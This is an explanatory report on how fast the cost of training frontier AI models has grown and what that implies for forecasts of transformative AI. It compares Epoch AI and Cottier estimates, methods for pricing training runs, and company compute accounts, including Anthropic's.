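# The growth rate of frontier AI training costs and what it implies for when transformative AI arrives

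## What training cost measures and why forecasters care about its growth

To train a large AI model, developers use a cluster of specialised chips to process huge quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. The cost of the computing power (or "compute") for this has risen fast. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute cost $2 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, all in 2023 dollars.

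Forecasters track training costs because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and compute costs money. They are most concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because that definition refers to consequences, no test score marks the arrival of transformative AI, and forecasters have to estimate the date from things they can measure, such as spending on training.

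Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, posed the question in its present form in January 2023, in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. Cottier estimated the training cost of 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Cost grew about 3.1 times a year across all of them, but only about 1.6 times a year among the largest systems since 2015, which suggested that growth at the top had already begun to slow. Cottier therefore recommended studying investment in AI, how developers divide their spending, and the revenue AI brings in. Knowing how these move together would help show whether the growth rate of large-scale training cost would "continue to decrease, remain steady, or increase". The answer would inform forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and how AI will affect the world in the meantime.

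Researchers can also count a training run's computing operations, but its dollar cost is closer to the economic burden and to what a developer is willing to spend. Chips get cheaper, so a run with ten times the operations of an older one may cost much less than ten times as much. Dollar costs also affect who can afford to build transformative AI. However, as Cottier noted, the public knows even less about developers' dollar costs than about their compute. Some of that may change, since one of the metrics in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is how a developer allocates its compute.

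### What the dollar figure covers

"Training cost" usually means the cost of compute for the final training run, which produces the released model. Researchers measure the size of that run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. This cost excludes earlier experiments and failed runs, data collection and preparation, researchers' pay, and inference, which is running the finished model for customers or inside the company.

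R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to make models, including experiments, data generation and final runs. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. For GPT-4, they estimated a hardware cost of about $90 million for the whole development, compared with $40 million for the hardware and energy of the final run. Neither figure includes pay and equity for researchers and engineers, which made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models they examined closely.

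If R&D spending were always the same multiple of the final training run's cost, say 2.5 times, both would grow at the same rate. Their growth rates differ if the ratio changes. For example, a developer that shifts its budget from one large run to thousands of experiments could have flat training costs while its R&D spending rises sharply. It has also become harder to define the final run. As Epoch AI explains, pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also spend heavily on generating synthetic data, training small models to copy large ones, and extra training in reasoning. Analysts who disagree about whether the compute for a synthetic dataset belongs to the run that uses it will get different trends.

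A cluster of chips outlasts a single training run, so analysts usually report the amortised cost, which is the part of the purchase price assigned to one run according to how much of the chips' useful life it uses. Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion and a run occupies all of it for three months. Cottier (2023) assumes that chips last two years, so the run uses an eighth of their life and costs $125 million. Cottier and colleagues (2024) instead assume that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve, roughly 28% over the first year, so the same run costs about $80 million if it starts when the chips are new. Both figures are far below the $1 billion needed upfront to buy the cluster. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortised cost. The purchase price is the better guide to who can afford to compete and how much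 they could lose, while the amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a given model was worth making.

The word "frontier" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the most capable models or to those trained with the most compute. These groups can differ, though people often treat them as the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic staff clarified that this includes the reinforcement learning after pre-training. Grok 4, which is about a year older, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's biggest models may have used more. Still, the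 trend for the most expensive training runs could have a different slope from the trend for the best models, which is the one that matters for forecasting transformative AI.

### The arithmetic of growth

Training costs multiply from year to year, so forecasters prefer to measure their growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. If costs grow by *g* OOM a year, they multiply by 10^*g* each year and double every 0.301/*g* years. Four growth rates recur in this literature.

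| OOM per year | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.6× | 18 months | Cottier, largest systems, 2015–2022 |
| 0.38 | 2.4× | 9.5 months | Cottier and colleagues, ten most compute-intensive models at each release, since 2016 |
| 0.49 | 3.1× | 7.4 months | Cottier, all systems, 2009–2022 |
| 0.54 | 3.5× | 6.7 months | Epoch AI's dashboard, late 2026 |

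The small differences between the growth rates in the left-hand column lead to large differences in cost over time. A tenfold rise in cost takes five years at 0.2 OOM a year but less than two years at 0.54.

Logarithms also give a simple link between dollars and compute. The compute in a run equals the dollars spent on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. The second factor depends mainly on price-performance, the computing speed a dollar of chips provides. Multiplication becomes addition on a log scale, so:

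growth of training compute = growth of training cost + growth of price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, has a figure for each term. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year (0.54 OOM), chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023 (0.17 OOM), and the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (0.70 OOM). Since 0.54 and 0.17 add up to 0.71, the identity holds to within rounding. On these numbers, about three quarters of the growth in compute comes from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper computation.

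This check is weaker than it looks. The dashboard doesn't include a period or derivation for the 3.5 figure, and if Epoch AI calculated it by dividing compute growth by price-performance growth, the agreement is guaranteed. Epoch AI's own table of model costs gives a slower rate, 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the identity implies that compute grows about 3.6 times a year, which is below Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. Differences in periods and samples may account for the gap, but anyone who combines a cost figure from one source with a compute figure from another should first check that they are consistent.

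The identity also assumes that developers keep their chips equally busy from year to year and replace them after the same length of time. In a small sample of 22 models, Epoch AI found that utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves, rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would add a further 0.04 OOM. Price-performance also moves in jumps. According to Epoch AI, it hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth in compute can therefore speed up for a year or two without a similar surge in spending.

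Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, also matters because it lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from this progress since a base year. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training cost, price-performance and algorithmic progress. Measuring algorithmic progress requires a common scale of capability across years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one such scale by combining many tests.

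Effective compute explains why the cost of training frontier models is rising while the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability is falling. This is why AI training can seem, in the news, to be getting both more expensive and cheaper. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the fall at roughly a factor of 1,000 within five years, or 0.6 OOM a year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4, which cost $40 million, would cost about $40,000 five years later. Frontier developers spend the same savings, plus additional money, on training a better model.

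### Falling, steady or rising growth

Cottier's three possibilities concern the growth rate of training costs. Costs still rise when that rate falls but stays positive, although slower growth is easy to mistake for falling costs. A hypothetical run might cost $1 billion today, with costs growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year.

If that rate holds for five years, the cost reaches about $316 billion. If growth instead falls by 0.1 OOM each year, from 0.5 OOM in the first year to 0.1 in the fifth, the cost still reaches $32 billion. Growth slows in log terms, but the cost rises by more dollars in the last year ($6.5 billion) than in the first ($2.2 billion). With price-performance improving at 0.17 OOM a year, the compute in the largest run grows more than 200-fold over the five years in this case. If the growth rate instead rises from 0.5 to 0.7 OOM in equal yearly steps,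 the cost reaches $1 trillion by the end of the fifth year.

One reason to expect cost growth to slow is that a cost that triples every year would soon reach the limit of what companies, and then whole economies, can pay. Some sources of growth would also run out even without a spending limit. Epoch AI attributes the rise in training compute since 2018 to chip speed growing 1.41 times a year, the number of chips per cluster 1.69 times, and the length of training runs 1.53 times. Longer runs cost more because they use up more of the chips' useful lives. But five more years of growth at that pace would stretch a three-month run to just over two years, and its original chips and methods would be badly out of date by the end. Run length therefore has to stop growing, and cost growth will slow unless developers buy chips even faster to make up for it.

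Forecasters who extrapolate the past trend assume steady growth. The argument for this is mostly the track record, and the growth can continue only if each new training run justifies the next. Cottier argued that growth could rise because investment should speed up once AI demonstrably has a major effect on the economy. Cottier thought the cost of the most expensive runs would probably grow faster than 0.3 OOM a year for two to five years before transformative AI, although Cottier's best guess for the whole period was lower. Growth could therefore follow different paths at different times, and a forecaster who fits one constant rate to the entire future averages over what may be the most interesting period.

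### From revenue to a date

Forecasters estimate when training cost will reach a given level by dividing the distance from today's cost, in orders of magnitude (OOM), by the growth in OOM per year, so the date depends heavily on the growth rate. In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Cottier did this for a threshold of $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. He started from Google's Minerva model of mid-2022, with an estimated cost of $3.27 million, which is 4.86 OOM below the threshold. The most expensive training run crosses the threshold in 2032 if cost grows by 0.49 OOM a year, and in 2047 if it grows by 0.2. An error of a factor of three in Minerva's estimated cost would move the 2032 date by only a year, compared with the 15-year difference between the two growth rates.

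That is still a date for a level of spending, and several more steps lead from there to transformative AI. The first is revenue, which pays for chips directly and, perhaps more importantly, persuades investors that later models will earn more. Investment follows with a lag. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so the money committed this year limits the training runs of two or three years from now. The developer then divides the resulting compute among customers, experiments and the final run. It can spend no more on that run than its willingness to pay, which is the most that it and its backers would spend given the return they expect. Ajeya Cotra made this quantity a central part of a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, assuming it would grow quickly at first and then no faster than the GDP of the richest country. Willingness to pay can't be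 observed directly, and an actual training cost is only a lower bound on it, since a developer may spend less because chips are scarce or because experiments look like a better use of them.

Price-performance and algorithmic progress determine how much effective compute a dollar of training spending buys. That rate is uncertain, as is the rate at which effective compute improves capability. A more capable model brings in more revenue, which can fund more training, and this feedback is the main reason to take seriously the possibility that training spending will keep rising. But revenue can also grow without an increase in training spending if the developer spends it on serving customers.

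To predict a date, the forecaster has to assume how much effective compute transformative AI requires. This is the most speculative number in the calculation, and its effect on the date depends on the growth rate. The following example ignores algorithmic progress for simplicity. If cost grows at 0.54 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and price-performance at 0.17, each OOM of uncertainty about the requirement adds about 1.4 years of uncertainty about the date. If cost growth drops to 0.2, the same OOM adds 2.7 years. Slower growth in spending therefore makes the expected date both later and more uncertain.

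## Estimates from past training runs

The growth rates of 1.6 to 3.5 times a year come mostly from regressions on past models. Researchers estimate what each model cost to train, plot the logarithm of the cost against the publication date, and fit a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate in OOM a year. The studies disagree mostly because they use different samples of models, cover different years and price compute differently.

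### From operations to dollars

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, measured the growth of training compute in operations rather than dollars. Using only about 15 models, it found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than an elevenfold increase each year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covered more than 120 systems. It either counted the operations directly from a model's design or multiplied the time the model's chips ran by their speed. It found a doubling time of about six months, or a fourfold increase each year.

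Two analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already extrapolated from the faster rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, and estimated the cost of the most expensive training run of 2021 at $450 million. In the 2023 study for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier was 70% confident that the true figure was below $45 million.

Cottier converted compute into dollars with a simple formula:

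training cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilisation × chip lifetime)

The term in brackets is the number of operations a dollar of hardware performs before its owner replaces it. Cottier assumed that training achieves 35% of a chip's peak speed and that chips last two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chip, which cost about $9,030 and has a peak speed of 112 trillion operations a second. At 35% of that speed for two years, one chip performs about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2.7 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, so this method puts its training cost at $1.1 million. Epoch AI's later figure of $2 million also covers servers, networking and energy.

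The assumed chip lifetime and utilisation strongly affect the estimated cost of a single model but not the growth rate. If chips last four years instead of two, every cost estimate halves and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate changes only if one of them changes over time. If utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, as Epoch AI's small sample suggests, assuming a constant 35% overstates growth by about 0.04 OOM a year.

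Cottier estimated the costs of all 124 systems using a trend line through 470 graphics chips, on which price-performance doubled roughly every 2.5 years. These costs grew by 0.51 OOM a year. Subtracting the growth in price-performance (about 0.12 OOM a year) from the growth in compute (about 0.65) gives nearly the same rate. For 48 systems trained on Nvidia chips, Cottier also used the prices of the actual chips. This roughly doubled the cost estimates, probably because Nvidia charges a large premium for data-centre chips, and gave a growth rate of 0.44 OOM a year. The trend-line prices also gave 0.44 for those 48 systems, so the slower growth came from the smaller sample, not the change in prices. Cottier's headline rate of 0.49 is a weighted mixture of the two results.

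The costs of individual systems are much less certain than the growth rate. Cottier estimated that PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, cost $3.2 million to train, while other analysts using cloud rental prices got between $9.2 million and $23.1 million. Cottier thought the true cost of a system was probably about twice the estimate from actual chip prices, but could be from 0.4 to 10 times that estimate.

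### How AlphaGo flattened the trend

Cottier ran a separate regression on 25 "large-scale" systems from October 2015 to June 2022, which used abnormally large amounts of compute for their time. Their cost grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (0.25 before rounding), with a 90% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4. This result is the main source of the idea that cost growth was already falling, and it depends heavily on two systems from 2017.

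Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go, and used most of their training compute to simulate games. Cottier estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million, about 5,000 times the trend for its date. No system in the data cost more until four years later, when Microsoft and Nvidia trained the language model Megatron-Turing NLG for $2.1 million. The most expensive system in the data was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million in mid-2022. The record cost therefore grew by only 0.07 orders of magnitude a year between AlphaGo Zero and Minerva. Because the AlphaGo systems' very high costs fall near the start of the seven-year window, they raise the left end of the fitted line and make its slope shallower.

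Cottier saw this problem but still thought that costs were growing more slowly for large-scale systems than for systems overall. Cottier checked AlphaGo's effect on the full set of systems, not on the large-scale ones. Costs in the full set grew by 0.44 OOM a year from September 2015 onwards, and by 0.58 OOM a year when the sample started just after the last AlphaGo system. The later start also removed other systems from 2015 to 2017, so AlphaGo may not account for the whole increase. Cottier also noted that the difference in growth rates couldn't last, because the average notable system would soon cost more than the large-scale ones.

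A 2024 Epoch AI analysis of training compute isolates the effect better. It covers models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released, with data up to May 2024. After 2018, compute in this group grew 4.2 times a year excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3 times a year including them. Including these two game-playing systems lowered the estimate by 0.10 OOM a year.

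Growth still slowed without them. Compute in the top ten had grown about sevenfold a year between 2010 and mid-2020. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. On this account, the slowdown was a one-off that left compute growing about fourfold a year. If chips improve by 0.14 OOM a year, costs would then grow about threefold a year, far faster than the 1.6 times a year that Cottier found for large-scale systems.

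### Three ways to price a training run

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough cost study and came a year after Cottier's earlier one. The first version covered 45 models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released, and the revised version covers 41. Both versions estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and the revised version gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

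Their preferred method starts from what the developer paid for the cluster. Cottier and colleagues take the price of a chip, add the rest of the server and the networking, and reduce the total for any time that passed before training began. They then charge the run for the value that the hardware loses while training is under way:

cost of hardware ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

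A year has 8,760 hours, and price-performance improves by 0.14 OOM a year, which makes old chips lose value. The last two terms multiply to 0.32, so a chip that trains for a full year costs the run about 32% of its starting value. Nvidia's A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Adding the server multiplies that by 1.66, and adding networking multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600. Training on a new A100 therefore costs about $1.13 an hour before electricity.

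The cloud method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips. It is much simpler, but its cost estimates are about twice as high on average, because cloud companies charge a margin and most frontier developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. The estimated growth rate is nearly the same, at 2.5 times a year.

Cottier and colleagues applied their third method, which adds experiments and staff pay, to only four models, too few for a growth rate.

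Developers rarely publish actual costs to compare these estimates with, but Meta did for OPT-175B, its 2022 replication of GPT-3. The training log records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud method gives $1.5 million and the preferred method $700,000. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the preferred method can be off by a factor of three or four when the developer used GPUs, and by a factor of five when it used TPUs, Google's own chips.

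The growth rate barely changed when Cottier and colleagues varied the rate at which chips lose value, the time between buying chips and using them, or the number of top models in the sample. But leaving out models trained on TPUs raised it from 2.4 to 3.0 times a year. Google has never sold TPUs, so the researchers estimated the production cost at about $5,000 per chip for all four generations. That makes Google's models look cheap. Epoch AI's table of model costs lists Gemini Ultra at $30 million and GPT-4 at $40 million, even though Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute.

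The TPU result probably reflects more than chip prices, because leaving out TPUs would also remove the two AlphaGo systems in Epoch AI's table, which DeepMind trained on TPUs. As a rough check, subtracting 0.14 OOM for better chips from the growth in top-ten compute gives cost growth of 2.4 times a year with AlphaGo in the sample and 3.0 times without it, the same as the estimates with and without TPUs. Some of that match may be luck, since the periods differ, but it suggests that AlphaGo held down the 2024 estimate too, though by much less than the 2023 one.

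Epoch AI extended the trend to newer models in Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*. The title implies that costs grow 2.8 times a year, which is noticeably faster than the regression supports. The text gives 2.4 times a year, or a doubling every nine and a half months. Epoch AI's model database page, *Data on AI Models*, still had the same mismatch in September 2025.

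### How much of the difference is acceleration

Estimates of cost growth for the biggest models rose from 1.6 times a year in 2023 to 2.4 in 2024 and 3.5 on Epoch AI's dashboard in November 2026. The variants within each study cover nearly the same range, so the rise may not mean that growth accelerated.

| Sample and pricing | Period | OOM per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 25 large-scale systems, trend-line prices | 2015–2022 | 0.2 | 1.6× |
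| Cottier, 48 systems on Nvidia chips, actual chip prices | 2009–2022 | 0.44 | 2.8× |
| Cottier, 124 systems, trend-line prices | 2009–2022 | 0.51 | 3.2× |
| Cottier, 83 systems published after AlphaGo, trend-line prices | 2017–2022 | 0.58 | 3.8× |
| Cottier and colleagues, top ten, preferred method | 2015–2023 | 0.38 | 2.4× |
| Cottier and colleagues, top ten, cloud prices | 2015–2023 | 0.40 | 2.5× |
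| Cottier and colleagues, top ten, without TPUs | 2015–2023 | 0.47 | 3.0× |
| Epoch AI, dashboard | not given | 0.54 | 3.5× |

The dashboard's 3.5 is above the 90% interval for the main 2024 estimate (2.0 to 2.9) but inside the interval for the version without TPUs (2.4 to 3.7). A different choice of models could therefore explain the higher figure even if the growth rate has been constant. The period covered probably matters too. The compute figure beside it covers only language models since 2020, which excludes AlphaGo and most other game-playing systems. If the cost figure covers the same models, much of the gap is unrelated to recent spending.

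Comparing the most expensive known runs in Epoch AI's table provides another check, one that doesn't rely on regressions. Cost rose from $2 million for GPT-3 in May 2020 to $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, a factor of 2.9 per year. It then grew at about the same rate, a factor of 3.0 per year, to reach $500 million for Grok 4 in July 2025.

Even this comparison depends on where it starts. Five months before GPT-3, OpenAI published OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and cost $4 million to train. Training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from OpenAI Five to Grok 4, compared with 2.9 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Including an expensive game-playing system near the start lowers the estimated growth rate, as it did with AlphaGo.

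The recent end of the trend is no more reliable, since it depends on a single model, Grok 4. The second most expensive entry, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B from July 2024, cost $50 million, only slightly more than GPT-4 had cost 16 months earlier. Someone fitting a trend to the records in mid-2024 could have concluded that growth had nearly stopped. Grok 4 then cost ten times as much as Llama. The table has no entries between August 2024 and Grok 4's release, so it doesn't show whether other developers' costs were growing similarly.

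Compute, for which there are more data, shows a similar pattern. In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether growth in the compute of notable models had sped up. It found no accelerating trend that fit clearly better than a simple exponential, although it couldn't rule out acceleration. The compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold at Meta, with wide error ranges. Epoch AI also projected forward from GPT-3 at four to five times a year and came close to the actual compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Extending that projection to July 2025 gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is near the bottom of that range.

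The overall evidence is consistent with frontier training costs growing about threefold a year between 2020 and 2025. The slowdown that Cottier reported was mostly an effect of the sample, and so is much of the apparent acceleration since then.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the price of 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train and wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which casts doubt on the data behind the recent trend. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same points on social media. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish also said that some of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

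Some outside estimators have already revised their numbers. In a comment under backslashN's post on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that training the Claude Opus 4 models took about as much compute as 50,000 H100 chips could supply. Nesov halved that to 25,000 after the disclosure, and named Mythos and Fable as models that could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

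A run of that size is not especially expensive by current standards. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in the 16-bit number format. The price then follows in a few steps:

1. At 40% utilisation, each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.
2. 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. That is about 32,000 chips running for three months.
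3. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million.

A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $185 million at 30% utilisation, or about $210 million at $3 an hour and 40% utilisation. Chips like the H100 run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the same run might cost only $70 million in that format. Two runs with equal FLOP counts can therefore differ in cost by a factor of two.

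Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a cost of $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. That is reasonably close to $140 million, given that estimates based on rental prices are usually higher than those from Epoch's preferred method. At Grok 4's rate, a Claude model that used the full 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026 would have cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-4 did more than three years earlier, which is growth of about 1.3 times a year, even slower than Cottier's large-scale trend.

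The figure of 1.3 compares two companies and leaves out whichever Claude models cost the most, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the new growth rate of frontier training costs. But some of the models under the limit advanced the frontier of capability, so for a while at least, developers could improve on the best models without tripling their spending each year.

Grok 4 still seems to be the largest publicly known training run. Epoch AI described it that way in September 2026, and its table of model costs had nothing larger in early December. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is at least five times what most of the 2026 Claude models took. That figure is an outside estimate, but it may not be too high even if, as Kaplan complained, the estimates for Claude are. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, while admitting that it can't see their data. If that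 belief is right, outsiders who assume average efficiency would overestimate Claude's compute, but not necessarily anyone else's.

### When developers stop publishing

Outside researchers can estimate growth rates despite a fair amount of random error. When Cottier multiplied each system's compute by a random factor between a half and two, the growth rates hardly changed, because errors in different directions cancel out. A bias that grows over time would distort the growth rate. This could happen because developers of older models often published the details needed to estimate their compute, while estimates for recent models involve more guesswork. If estimates were accurate five years ago and are now three times too high, the fitted growth rate would be too high by roughly 0.1 OOM a year, and a measured 3.5 times a year would really be about 2.8.

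An error of a factor of three is plausible. Epoch AI labels the records in its database by reliability. It considers "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within 10 and "speculative" ones to within 30.

Missing models are a bigger problem than inaccurate estimates. Epoch AI's cost table has no Anthropic models, nothing from OpenAI after GPT-4, and nothing from Google after Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. These companies make most of the leading models. Choosing the top ten models by training compute works only if researchers know the compute of every serious candidate. Otherwise the sample is the top ten among models whose developers disclose enough for an estimate, and its growth rate may reflect changes in disclosure as much as changes in spending.

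Some of the most advanced models are missing from such a database because their developers haven't released them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is well ahead of the company's best released model.

Those charts are a new kind of disclosure. OpenAI published its pretraining loss over time in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and lower is better. Outsiders can see from the curve that models are improving, but they can't work out the cost of training, because more compute and better algorithms both reduce the loss and the curve doesn't separate their effects. The curve also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become a significant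 part of training.

The biggest gap in the public data is the past year and a half. If the largest run had kept growing four to five times a year after Grok 4, someone would by now have trained a model with about 3.5 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would have cost $1.7 billion if costs grew 2.4 times a year, or $2.9 billion if they grew 3.5 times a year. No such run is public. Developers may have scaled up more slowly, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests Anthropic did for most of its models, or they may have trained much larger models without saying so. It isn't possible to tell which from a regression on public data, and the two explanations imply very different future growth rates.

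## Company accounts and the division of spending

Company accounts can partly fill the gap in public data since mid-2025. They record total spending on compute, including spending on models not shown outside the company. Anthropic published unusually full accounts in autumn 2026, when it filed for a US stock-market listing.

### How fast the compute bill has grown

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has roughly tripled. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. The midpoints of those periods are 3.1 years apart, so spending grew by a factor of 4.2 a year.

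The totals for the years in between come from press reports of cloud spending, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses to estimate how many chips each company had. OpenAI's 2026 figure is planned spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
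| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | $18.8 billion in nine months | $50 billion (planned) |

Anthropic's spending grew 5.8-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, so the average of 4 times a year combines two very different years. Growth then sped up again in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Dina also reports that compute took 48% of second-quarter revenue, or about $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Quarterly spending therefore almost tripled between the first quarter and the third.

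Part of that jump came from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, and the whole quarter's bill would have been $8.2 billion. In that case, growth in dollars would overstate growth in compute by up to a fifth. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as data centres dedicated to it open, so its bill could later grow more slowly than its compute.

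Anthropic's spending is also hard to reconcile with data on electrical power. Its cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of that year, about three quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9. Epoch AI suggests several explanations: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, it may pay less because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's in-house chips, or the two figures may use different accounting. OpenAI may also have been biased in estimating a competitor's capacity. OpenAI's own spending and power figures agree well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2025 based on its cloud spending, and 1.74 million based on its power capacity.

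### Research, customers and staff

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent most of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on R&D to develop models, and that serving customers took less than a third, by one estimate. Those shares amount to more than $4.5 billion for R&D and less than $3 billion for serving customers.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. The R&D figure is Anthropic's spending on training models as reported by the news site The Information, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI counts all of the remaining 60%, the cost of serving customers, as inference compute. The two figures add up to the reported cloud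 bill of $6.8 billion, which supports the estimates, though less strongly than if the reported figures hadn't all come from the same news site. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

Epoch AI has firmer data for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
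|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Counting only compute, R&D took 60% of spending at Anthropic, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two Chinese companies combined. MiniMax and Z.ai also had few customers to serve, so the R&D share will probably fall as a company's sales grow.

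Anthropic's 2026 figures don't fit that pattern. Its sales rose steeply, yet the share of compute used to serve customers seems to have fallen from 40% to under a third. Serving customers may have become much cheaper relative to what they pay, or the filing and the leaked figures may be based on different definitions of R&D and inference. Data from three companies, only one of them at the frontier, aren't enough to establish the trend in the R&D share.

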